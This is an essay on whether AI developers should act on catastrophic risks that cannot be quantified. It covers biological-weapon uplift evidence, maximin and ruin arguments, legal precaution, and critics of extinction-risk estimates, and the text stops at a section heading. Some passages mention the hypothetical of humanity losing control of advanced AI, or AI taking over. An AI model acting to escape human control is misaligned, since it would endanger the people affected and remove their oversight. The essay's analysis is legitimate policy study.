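# Precaution when an AI risk cannot be quantified: should developers act as if the risk is real?

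## The question and the form of a precautionary argument

AI developers sometimes face a possible catastrophe whose probability nobody can estimate with confidence. Should they act as if the danger were real? Regulators, lawyers and philosophers have debated similar questions since the 1970s, at first about pollution and later about genetically modified crops and other new technologies. The rules that came out of those debates are collectively called the precautionary principle. They share the idea that people may, or must, guard against a serious harm before science has established that it will happen.

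One well-documented AI case concerns biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4. Its safety policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (some training in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) in obtaining or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote at the release that it had not yet determined whether the model needed those safeguards. It added them anyway, and later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" such help to people with basic training.

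The company had some evidence pointing towards danger. In its trials, novices attempted weapon-related work with different tools, and biosecurity experts graded the results. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, performance with Claude Opus 4 was "significantly greater" than with Google search or earlier models.

Evidence from a real laboratory is harder to interpret. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience through eight weeks of practical work in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Participants received only safety training and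 a four-hour lesson on language models, and had to work out for themselves which methods and materials to use. Their tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the group with language models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%).

That result is only weakly reassuring, because it rests on nine successes in all. The statistical range for the effect runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut a novice's chances by three quarters, more than doubled them, or had an effect anywhere in between. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People who had the models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.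 The trial gives some reason to expect a modest benefit but no proof of a large one. By the time it came out in February 2026, developers had newer models to decide about.

So a developer may have good tests that neither show nor rule out that its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Repeating the tests with more people would narrow the range of estimates of how much the model helps, but would not by itself give the probability of an attack, which a decision about release seems to require.

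### Risk in the narrow sense and unquantifiable risk

In everyday speech, a risk is any possible harm. The economist Frank Knight used the word more narrowly. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) kept "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known examples of the second kind. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) pointed out that roulette is not uncertain in this sense, because anyone can work out the odds. He wrote that "we simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, or the date at which a new invention will become obsolete.

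A risk in the narrow sense is a possible harm whose probability people know or can estimate on an agreed basis. An unquantifiable risk, which economists also call Knightian uncertainty, is a possible harm for which nobody can give a probability on a basis that informed people share. Many individuals still name a figure, but they have no method that would persuade others to accept it.

The distinction matters because the usual way of weighing dangers needs probabilities. The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A $2 million safeguard that removes a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 billion is therefore worth buying, since it saves $10 million in expectation. As Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) observe in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, the European Union's AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of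 the probability of a harm and its severity, so a very large harm can make up for a small probability.

Zanotti and colleagues think that general-purpose AI systems, which can do many tasks that nobody specifically trained them for, often leave their developers in this position. In their example, anyone can foresee that somebody will try to trick a model that writes code into writing a computer virus, but it is unclear how to assign that a probability before many people are using the model. The probability of a biological attack is even harder to estimate. Somebody has to want to carry one out, turn to the model for help, get past any filters, obtain the materials, succeed in the laboratory work and release the result. The laboratory trial gives a wide range for part of one of these steps. There is no comparable experiment for attackers' intentions, and no long record of AI-assisted attacks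 from which to estimate a probability.

The line between quantifiable and unquantifiable risk is blurry. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating uncertainty as a matter of degree, with quantifiable risk as a special case and room for reasonable belief even where risk cannot be quantified. Two well-informed people might agree that a novice is unlikely to carry out a successful attack this year, yet give probabilities that differ by a factor of a thousand. They know something, but not enough to decide what to do by multiplying probability by harm.

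The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reserves the word "ignorance" for a worse condition, in which people do not even know all the possible outcomes. The weapons case does not fit that definition, because everybody can name the outcome they fear and the dispute is over how seriously to take it.

### The Rio Declaration and the Wingspread Statement

The precautionary principle grew out of cases in which waiting for proof had gone badly. Asbestos is the standard example. Regulators long disregarded the danger because nobody had proved that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time scientists established the link, it was often too late to prevent severe harm. In the 1970s German lawmakers began to act before the evidence was conclusive. Under the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, roughly "principle of foresight", they restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests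 and seas. The countries around the North Sea adopted a version in 1987 to guide the regulation of pollutants (Turner and Hartzell, 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*).

Two later texts became the standard formulations, and they ask for quite different things.

The Rio Declaration came from a 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, its Principle 15 forbids states to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. This demand is modest because it rules out only one reason for doing nothing. Turner and Hartzell, following an earlier critic, note that someone who takes no precautions at all still conforms to it, so long as they do not justify this by appealing to scientific uncertainty. If the same rule applied to AI, a developer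 could, without breaking it, decline to add safeguards because they annoy customers.

About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement at a conference in the United States in 1998. They declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causes and effects. They added that the proponent of the activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, gives the example of a company that wants to build a plant near a fragile piece of land. The company would have to show that the plant is safe, whereas under the older approach regulators had to show that it was dangerous before they could restrict it.

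When a developer's tests are inconclusive, the burden of proof can decide whether it may release a model without further measures. If critics have to prove that the model helps novices, the developer may release it, because the trial described above showed no significant effect. If the developer has to prove that the model does not help, the same trial is not enough, because the data are compatible with a doubling of a novice's chances.

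Even Wingspread leaves several questions unanswered. Turner and Hartzell complain that because its central sentence is in the passive, it does not specify who should take the measures or who should pay for them. It also sets no standard for the proof that the proponent owes. A developer could be required to make a convincing case or to demonstrate the complete absence of danger, and no maker of a general-purpose product could meet the second requirement.

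### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. The damage condition specifies the kind of harm, the knowledge condition specifies how well supported the link between the activity and the harm must be, and the remedy is what people must then do. Turner and Hartzell summarise and build on Manson's paper. Carter and Peterson state the common form in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*: if the damage condition and the knowledge condition hold, then the remedy follows.

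Each part can move independently, and moving any of them makes the whole principle more or less demanding.

| Part | What it settles | A weaker principle | A stronger principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage condition | How bad the harm must be | Only a catastrophe counts | Any harm to health counts |
| Knowledge condition | How well supported it must be | Good evidence of cause and effect | A bare possibility |
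| Remedy | What people must then do | Pay for more research | Stop the activity |

The first two rows are easy to read backwards. A strict knowledge condition makes the principle weak, because fewer dangers meet the condition, so the principle rarely applies.

Suppose a government begins with the weakest setting of all three: where there is good evidence that a model could cause a catastrophe, its developer must do more research. Hardly anybody would object, and a developer that already runs tests might not have to change its behaviour. If the government then loosens only the knowledge condition, so that a bare possibility is enough, the rule covers almost every general-purpose model, because it is hard to prove that no user could ever cause a catastrophe with one. The burden on developers is still light, since they only have to do research. But if the government also changes the remedy from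 research to a ban, it prohibits the industry.

Manson criticized a version near that end of the scale, which he named the catastrophe principle. Its damage condition is a catastrophe and its knowledge condition is mere possibility. He objected that the precaution might lead to a catastrophe too, so the principle counts equally against taking it. Many of the principle's defenders reply by requiring better evidence before it applies. But Turner and Hartzell argue that if the standard of evidence is set too high, the principle no longer covers cases of scientific uncertainty, which are the ones people wanted it for. A workable standard has to lie somewhere between "possible" and "proved", but ruling out the two extremes does not determine where.

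One natural suggestion is that the damage condition should set the knowledge condition, so that the worse the harm, the less evidence people need before they act. Carter and Peterson grant that this gives sensible results at the extremes, since restricting an activity on little evidence looks draconian if the expected damage is slight and prudent if it is massive. But they worry about who decides how bad the damage is. For example, an environmental regulator would count the extinction of a salmon species as severe, while a construction company might not. The suggestion works better for mass death from an engineered disease, which regulators and AI companies would both call a catastrophe.

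They also point out that the knowledge condition contains two separate quantities, how likely the activity is to cause the harm and how well supported that estimate is. A person might know for certain that one activity has a 0.3 chance of wiping out a species, and have only a weakly justified belief that another has a 0.8 chance. A rule that requires only "enough evidence" does not determine which activity to restrict. The developer with an inconclusive trial has the same problem, because the large effects that its data do not rule out are also the ones with the least support.

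### The example argument

A precautionary argument is an argument from a possible serious harm and incomplete knowledge to the conclusion that someone should take a protective measure. In the biological weapons case, the developer's argument has the following steps.

1. The model may give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon.
2. An attack with such a weapon would be catastrophic.
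3. The developer cannot rule out that the model gives this help.
4. Safeguards cost little by comparison.
5. When a harm is catastrophic, cannot be ruled out and is cheap to guard against, one should act as if it is real.

So the developer should add the safeguards.

Premise 2 meets Manson's damage condition. Premises 1 and 3 together meet the knowledge condition, although they mean nearly the same thing if "may" is read loosely. Premise 4 has no counterpart in the three-part scheme. It is closer to the Rio Declaration's requirement that measures be "cost-effective", and it keeps the argument from recommending ruinous measures against every imaginable disaster. Premise 4 has some support in the case of the filters on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reported that they required only a moderate amount of extra computing, but acknowledged that they would sometimes block legitimate questions.

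The first four premises describe a model, an attack, a state of knowledge and a price, although words such as "catastrophic" already involve some judgement. These four alone do not imply anything about what anybody should do. Premise 5 is a precautionary principle, with its own damage condition, knowledge condition and remedy, and it connects the facts to a conclusion about how to act.

A homeowner cannot rule out that a meteorite will destroy her house. The loss would be terrible for her, and insurance against it might cost a few pence a year. She may accept all of that and still not buy the insurance because she thinks the chance is too small to consider. She is rejecting premise 5, not misjudging meteorites or insurance, because the premise contains no probability. It applies to a harm with a chance of one in ten or one in ten billion, provided that nobody can rule the harm out. Anyone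 defending the premise has to explain why the developer's position differs from hers. One obvious reply is that she has a fair idea of her odds and the developer does not.

Disputes over the example argument are therefore of two kinds. If one person thinks the filters impose little burden and another thinks they seriously hinder legitimate research in biology, they disagree about premise 4, and a survey of biologists would help. If both accept the first four premises but only one accepts the conclusion, a laboratory trial cannot settle their disagreement.

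The argument also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that helping a novice makes an attack more likely, which is needed to connect premise 3, about such help, to premise 5, about a harm. The second is that the safeguards would work. Turner and Hartzell question, as a general matter, how anyone could know which measures will be effective without some understanding of the causes that are supposed to be uncertain. This problem is milder in the weapons case than in ecology, because a developer can test directly whether a filter stops a model from answering dangerous questions, even without knowing how many people would have asked them.

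### What acting as if the risk is real can mean

The remedy is the vaguest part of premise 5. Sandin (2004), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Concept of Precaution*, found little agreement in the wider debate on what taking precautions means. Turner and Hartzell list four kinds of measure: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, limiting it if it occurs, and arranging in advance to repair it.

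An AI developer's options run from mild to drastic. It can keep selling the model while it studies the danger through further trials and with outside experts. It can add safeguards, such as filters that block questions about weapons, or security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system, which a thief could use to run it without any filter). It can delay the release until better tests or filters exist. Or it can withdraw the model or never finish it. A developer that does any of these might fairly claim to be taking the risk seriously.

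One difficulty is that "act as if the risk is real" doesn't specify what the developer should assume. It could act as it would on learning that its model really does help novices, in which case Anthropic's policy already specified the safeguards required. Or it could act as it would on learning that a customer was going to use the model to kill thousands of people next month, in which case nobody would think a filter enough. Both responses treat a danger as real, but they differ in how much of the chain from model to attack the developer treats as certain.

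The choice also affects premise 4. A filter may well be a small burden compared with an epidemic. Abandoning a model is a much larger loss, both to the company and to everyone who would have put it to good use, and a long delay falls somewhere in between. The argument as it stands therefore supports only safeguards. Anyone who wants to use it to justify "delay" or "stop" has to show that the losses from those measures are also comparatively small, or defend a version of premise 5 without the condition about cost.

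Four answers to the developer's question compete.

- Yes: where the worst outcome is intolerable and nobody can supply the odds, the developer should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule that decision theorists call maximin.
- No: a danger that nobody can assess is not a sufficient reason to accept definite costs, and a developer that acted on every such danger could hardly act at all.
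- Yes, in proportion: the developer should settle on a rough probability, admit that it is rough, and take as much precaution as that figure justifies.
- Safeguards until the danger is ruled out: this is the rule that developers have written for themselves, and under it an inconclusive test counts as a reason to protect the model more heavily.

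## The case for acting as if the risk is real

The law professor Matthew Tokson has applied maximin to AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he asks readers to imagine government scientists who report a substantial risk that a new technology will do enormous harm to the public. They cannot put a figure on the risk, but most researchers in the field expect the technology to be remarkably dangerous. Tokson thinks the missing figure does not justify government inaction. He was answering the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that the risk of extinction from AI is too uncertain to justify restricting developers.

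Tokson argues that when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and nobody can work out its costs and benefits, policymakers should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He concludes that governments should regulate AI now, because its future is uncertain and most experts in the field think it poses a substantial risk of catastrophe. His example of a suitable first step was SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on the developers of the most advanced models. The state's governor vetoed it two weeks after the article came out.

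### How maximin chooses

Suppose a developer cannot tell whether its model would help a novice make a biological weapon. The illustrative numbers below measure how bad each outcome is, with 0 for releasing a harmless model without safeguards.

| | The model gives no real help | The model gives real help | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Add no safeguards | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |

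If the danger is unreal, adding safeguards scores −1, because they use computing power and block some innocent questions. If the danger is real, adding them scores −10, because they stop the worst attacks but let some lesser harm through, and going without them scores −1,000. The developer compares −10 with −1,000 and adds the safeguards, without needing to know how likely it is that the danger is real.

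Maximin doesn't need these exact numbers either. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it requires only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. That is a great advantage when information is scarce, but it also means that the size of the differences doesn't affect the answer. If −1,000 became −11, maximin would still recommend safeguards. In the encyclopedia's example, one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

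The figures in the table also depend on the safeguards working. If a determined attacker might get past the filters and carry out the full attack, the worst outcome with safeguards is −1,001, because the loss from the filters is added to the loss from the attack. The worst outcome without safeguards is still −1,000, so under strict maximin the developer should leave the filters off.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a case like this, in which a lake is dying and a chemical might save it. The chemical would harm the animals that drink the water, and the lake might die regardless. Under maximin, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, the right choice is to do nothing. Hansson accepts that answer because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Few people who favour filters on AI models would accept the same reasoning about filters. Real filters make an attack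 less likely but still possible, and maximin doesn't count the lower likelihood as a benefit.

A related rule, minimax regret, avoids this problem. For each option, the developer works out its largest possible regret, meaning how much worse off it could be than if it had chosen the best option for the circumstances. It then picks the option with the smallest such regret. With safeguards, the largest regret is 1, the loss from adding filters that turned out to be unnecessary or useless. Without them, it is 990, the harm that working filters would have prevented. Under this rule, the developer chooses the safeguards without using probabilities, although it does need to know the sizes of the outcomes as well as their order. Tokson uses a looser test, counting regulation as justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk". This is sensible, but it no longer compares worst cases.

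### Gardiner's conditions

John Rawls made maximin famous by using it in his theory of justice, but he did not think it was a good rule for most decisions. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes him calling it a rule of thumb for special circumstances. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's account of those circumstances into a version of the precautionary principle.

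In Gardiner's example, option A will either bring you $100 or get you shot, and option B will bring you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice, because the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot. But if you knew that A was almost certain to bring the $100 and B the slap, you might well prefer A.

He recommends maximin only when four conditions hold:

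- Nobody has trustworthy probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Only some of the decisions AI developers face meet all four conditions. Adding a safeguard and halting development are useful test cases because people defend both as responses to the same ignorance about the risk.

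The lack of trustworthy probabilities is much the same problem whether the proposed response is a filter or a halt, but Tokson makes this condition harder to meet. He argues that experts can estimate the risk of extinction by multiplying the chances of its parts: that somebody builds an AI far more capable than people, that its goals conflict with people's, and that a displaced species dies out. He says each part has precedents, such as the extinctions humans have caused. Policymakers don't need maximin if such estimates are reliable, because they can calculate expected values, but it is less clear how unreliable estimates show that the risk is substantial. Tokson needs the estimates to be good enough to show that the risk is not trivial, but too rough to show anything more. This position is coherent, but it already includes a judgement of probability.

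The condition about gains is easier to meet for adding filters than for halting. A developer that adds filters keeps nearly all the value of its model and can fairly say that it cares little about the loss, whereas halting gives up all of that value. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

Gardiner faced the same difficulty over climate change. He argued that the condition held there because the cost of stabilising emissions, although large, was manageable for the world economy. Sunstein doubts this, and expects higher energy prices to increase unemployment and poverty. Someone who wants to halt AI could similarly argue that a halt would leave the world no poorer than it is today. But a patient whose disease a future model would help to cure has a lot to gain above that minimum.

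Advocates of a halt have a better reply if they adopt the economist Jonathan Aldred's reading of the condition, which the encyclopedia reports. He takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. They can then admit that the gains from AI would be enormous and still insist that those gains could not make up for human extinction. This argument is much less convincing for an attack that kills thousands of people, because better medicine might save as many. So on Aldred's reading a halt can meet the condition, but only if the feared outcome is far worse than most of the harms that developers test for.

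Both decisions satisfy the condition about unacceptable alternatives, since an unprotected release could lead to mass death. But if one company halts while its competitors continue, the worst outcome is still possible. A halt would have to cover most of the industry to guarantee anything like the safety that maximin is supposed to provide.

As for realism, the trial by Hong and colleagues gives some experimental support to the fear behind the filters. People who call for a general halt usually fear that humanity will lose control of its AI systems and perhaps die out. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) want states to regulate AI for this reason, but they class this risk among the threats whose existence scientists dispute.

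Sunstein worries that an argument with such strict conditions is trivial. If people could remove an unknown chance of catastrophe by paying $1, they obviously should, and they hardly need a principle to see that. The argument for filters is close to this trivial case, but it is still a useful reply to a company that refuses to add filters because nobody has proved the danger. But where precaution is expensive, and people therefore disagree about it, Gardiner's conditions often aren't met.

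Sunstein suggests asking instead how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people lose by avoiding it. If a new technology could bring anything from $2 billion a year in net benefits to a loss of $10 million, maximin would require banning it. A country that can easily afford to lose $10 million has little reason to do so.

*There is no core to precaution* disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle matches people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation together match those intuitions better, and that no single decision rule can capture precaution. If so, a halt might be a sensible precaution even though it fails Gardiner's conditions, but it would need another defence. The best-known candidate is an argument about ruin.

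### The argument from ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose that nobody should take an action suspected of threatening severe harm to public health or the environment worldwide without near-certainty that it is safe. Their reason is that such actions risk ruin, which they define as the total and irreversible failure of a system. A small risk of ruin looks reasonable on its own, but ruin becomes certain if people keep taking such risks.

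If each exposure carries a probability *p* of ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance of ruin each time, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 500 is below 1%.

Average benefit can be a bad guide in such cases, as a repeated gamble shows. Suppose each round gives a 99% chance of increasing your wealth by a tenth and a 1% chance of losing everything permanently. The average gain is 8.9% a round, so someone who looks only at expected value would keep playing. If many people each play 100 rounds, their average wealth grows about 5,000-fold, but 63% of them are bankrupt. The average is high only because the survivors are about 14,000 times richer than when they started. After 500 rounds, the average is higher still, but more than 99% are bankrupt. A person who keeps playing gets no share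 of the other players' winnings. Humanity is in that person's position because it has only one civilisation to gamble with.

The argument from ruin holds even if the gains are huge and people care about them a great deal, because ruin would wipe out past gains and prevent all future ones. This makes it a better argument for halting than maximin, which depends on people caring little about the gains.

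The ruin argument holds only if the risk is repeated and doesn't shrink too fast. If the first exposure has a 1% chance of ruin and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total chance stays below 2% no matter how many exposures follow. An AI developer might claim that its risk shrinks this way because it learns from every release. A critic could reply that each new model is more capable than the last, so the risk is more likely to grow. The ruin argument gives no way to tell which of them is right.

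The size of the risk matters too, even though any constant risk leads to ruin eventually. At one chance in a billion per year, ruin would take about 700 million years to become more likely than not. Someone who wants to halt AI development this decade therefore has to argue that the risk is much larger than that.

Finally, the loss has to be irrecoverable. Taleb and colleagues distinguish genetically modified organisms, which they regard as a risk of global harm, from nuclear energy, whose harms they consider more limited and better understood. A biological attack that killed thousands would be horrifying, but humanity would recover from it. Humanity might not recover from an engineered pandemic that spread around the world. Ten years after Taleb and colleagues wrote, Sunstein said that their main example, genetically modified crops, looked badly out of date as a case for this type of precaution,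 which shows how hard it is to identify a danger of ruin in advance.

### Whether incalculable harms call for more caution

Rupert Read, a philosopher and one of Taleb's co-authors, argues in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning* that a serious harm calls for more caution when nobody can calculate it than when somebody can. He thinks people who treat ignorance as a reason to wait for more research, as many do, have it backwards. He addresses those who reject action on climate change because they distrust climate models. If the models are unreliable, the climate may turn out much better or much worse than they predict, and he argues that people who distrust them should be more worried about the second possibility. When the possible gain is relatively small and the possible loss is open-ended, he thinks nobody needs a detailed model to decide.

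Whether he is right depends on what is uncertain. Suppose a known hazard has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, which is an average of 100 deaths. If the probability is instead equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the average is still 100, so the doubt makes no difference. But if the probability is a firm 1% and the death toll is equally likely to be 1,000 or 100,000, the average rises to 505. A death toll cannot fall below zero, but it can be far higher than anyone expected. So when the size of a harm is open-ended, uncertainty about the size is a reason for more caution than a middling estimate would suggest.

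It does not follow that incalculable harms in general deserve more caution than calculable ones. A known 50% chance of 10,000 deaths is worse than either version of the hazard above. Read claims that incalculable risks are always *potentially* at least as harmful as calculable ones, which leaves out how likely the harm is.

Read would probably object to this averaging because he thinks it is wrong to gamble with some harms even when the odds are known. Many people share that view, but it applies equally to harms we can calculate, so it doesn't support the idea that a harm is worse because we can't calculate it.

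His argument also assumes that there is relatively little to gain from taking the risk, which fits the case for safeguards better than the case for a halt. A developer gains little by leaving out its filters and might contribute to an enormous harm. But the gains from developing AI at all are as hard to bound as the harms, so ignorance widens the range of possible outcomes in both directions.

Read's approach to new technology in general lies between these two responses. If a technology's effects could spread uncontrollably, he would test it for a very long time in closed conditions. He would introduce other potentially harmful technologies slowly and on a small scale. He gives the example of refrigerators, in which manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons. These chemicals damaged the ozone layer slowly enough for governments to respond. He writes that if manufacturers had used bromine instead,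 they would have destroyed the ozone layer before anybody could save it. Introducing bromine slowly would have left time to notice the damage. A slow introduction would also leave time to notice dangerous uses of an AI model that come to light only after release, provided that the first small group of users can reveal them.

### Precaution in AI law

Druzin and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that states already have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They argue that precaution, which began as a principle of environmental law, has become a general principle that also covers health and dangerous technologies. They think AI meets the Rio Declaration's test of a threat of "serious or irreversible damage" because so many AI experts are alarmed. They combine this principle with the right to life in human rights treaties, which obliges states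 to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

Several courts have taken precaution seriously. In a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said states had to act where the evidence was insufficient but there were "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 it said states must apply a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The European Union's Court of Justice has accepted restrictions on products when studies of their dangers were inconclusive.

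Druzin and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that other rulings count against a legal duty of precaution. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. The sea tribunal's favourable opinions concern the marine environment, and extending them to a duty to prevent human extinction by AI would be a considerable step. Druzin and colleagues also set out a weaker reading, on which precaution permits states to restrict a product but does not oblige them to. The European rulings support that reading well. A government that restricted AI models on inconclusive evidence could cite them in its defence, but a citizen trying to force an unwilling government to act would have a much harder case.

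Druzin and colleagues go furthest on the burden of proof. They think that states should keep AI products off the market until the possible harms, including any threat to human existence, are fully understood, and that developers should have to supply the proof because they hold most of the relevant information. They cite as precedent a 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic, which required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste to report studies showing that it would not be hazardous. They concede that reversing the burden of proof does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice declined to do so in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

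The precedent is also easier to satisfy than the rule they propose for AI. Scientists can study where a particular kind of waste will go and what it will do to fish, but no developer could fully understand every use of a general-purpose model beforehand. Taken literally, the proposal would ban such models. The Californian bill would have required only that developers assess whether a model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm and take reasonable care to prevent it.

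In early 2025, when Druzin and colleagues wrote, no treaty or major AI law dealt specifically with the risk of extinction. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI as an "unacceptable risk" and sets other duties according to the level of risk. A Council of Europe treaty adopted in 2024 requires its parties to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, but the test is whether those uses are compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

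Both sides of the legal argument cite Sunstein. Critics of AI regulation point to his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, in which he attacks the strong form of the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues reply that in the same book he defends an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle", which calls for a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. In his 2024 essay, which discusses AI directly, Sunstein is more hesitant. He still thinks maximin may be reasonable under real uncertainty, but he sees serious problems if eliminating the worst case would also eliminate very large benefits.

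### Likelihood and the exclusion of fantasies

A familiar objection to maximin is that it ignores how likely the worst case is. In the encyclopedia's example, the first option has payoffs of 7 or 6, and the second has payoffs of 15 or 5. If each option had a 99% chance of yielding its better payoff, choosing the first, as maximin requires, would be absurd. Economists made the same complaint about Rawls, arguing that only someone infinitely averse to risk would let the worst case decide everything.

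Sunstein thinks this complaint fails when people have no probabilities, because it relies on them. He adds that such complete ignorance is rare. Regulators can usually give a range, perhaps a chance of catastrophe between 1% and 5%. If they knew that the chance was between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin would give the catastrophe as much weight as if the chance were 20%, and the economists' complaint would be fair. The complaint therefore gets stronger as people learn more. AI developers are somewhere in between, since they know something about the chance of an attack but cannot estimate it closely.

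The other objection is that if likelihood doesn't matter, any fantasy can trigger the rule. A developer cannot strictly rule out that its model will provoke an alien invasion, which would be worse than any commercial loss. Gardiner requires outcomes to be realistic in order to exclude such cases, but it is hard to define "realistic" without mentioning probability. Sunstein remarks in a footnote that anyone who can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic must be able to assign some probabilities.

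The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the encyclopedia describes, tries to separate the two. He calls a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, for example because it resembles known cases or fits well with accepted theories. A threat can therefore be plausible even if it is almost certain not to happen. This test excludes the aliens but not the homeowner's meteorite, because scientists know that meteorites sometimes hit buildings. No test that leaves out probability can explain why she is right to ignore the danger.

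Read relies on judgement instead. He imagines someone who fears the revenge of a Giant Pumpkin, and says that people can tell mad threats from credible ones without a formula. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, he argues that a doubt needs grounds before anybody has to answer it. That seems right for mad threats, but people disagree about threats that are not mad. Read says that he is "less bothered than some" by the prospect of AI taking over, partly because he expects climate change to bring down civilisation first. Tokson says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. Druzin and colleagues, who share his conclusion, write that most of the experts who warn of this threat do not claim that it is highly probable. These writers all favour precaution in general, but their judgements about AI differ widely.

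So "realistic outcomes only" answers the objection about fantasies, but it brings back a judgement of probability. That judgement can be rough. A person may be confident that a danger is more likely than one in a million without knowing whether it is closer to one in a thousand or one in ten, and that may be enough to justify a cheap safeguard against a catastrophe. The drawback is a sharp cut-off. If the line is at one in a million, a danger just above it can determine the whole decision, while one just below it is ignored.

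The cut-off does little harm for the filters. The trial evidence makes help to novices hard to dismiss as a fantasy, though the later steps to an attack are less well supported, and a developer that sets the cut-off in the wrong place wastes only a modest amount of money. With a halt, the same mistake could deprive the world of most of what AI has to offer, or leave it exposed to the catastrophe. People who disagree about halting AI mostly disagree about how likely that catastrophe is, and maximin offers no way to settle that question.

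## The case against acting on a risk nobody can assess

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists Tokson was answering, doubt that anybody can settle that question at present. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay for their newsletter (now called AI as Normal Technology), they argue that the probabilities people give for human extinction from AI are guesses, and that governments should not restrict AI development because of them.

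Such figures still get a lot of attention. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, recently put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. In September 2026 the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* expresses dismay that so few people had asked where the number came from.

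### No comparable cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic: point to similar past events, deduce the answer from a theory, or ask for trust in the forecaster's own judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the group always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. In 2015, forecasters considering whether Greece would leave the euro could have compared an exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. The choice is harder still for extinction from AI. People have proposed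 animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build an AI far more capable than people, or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has destroyed a civilisation, but scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. This works because asteroids are a purely physical system. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how governments behave, and nobody has reliable equations for either. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs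 about as much as a brain. Even a correct estimate would not show whether people would lose control of such an AI.

That leaves personal judgement, and informed people's judgements differ enormously.

### What forecasters said

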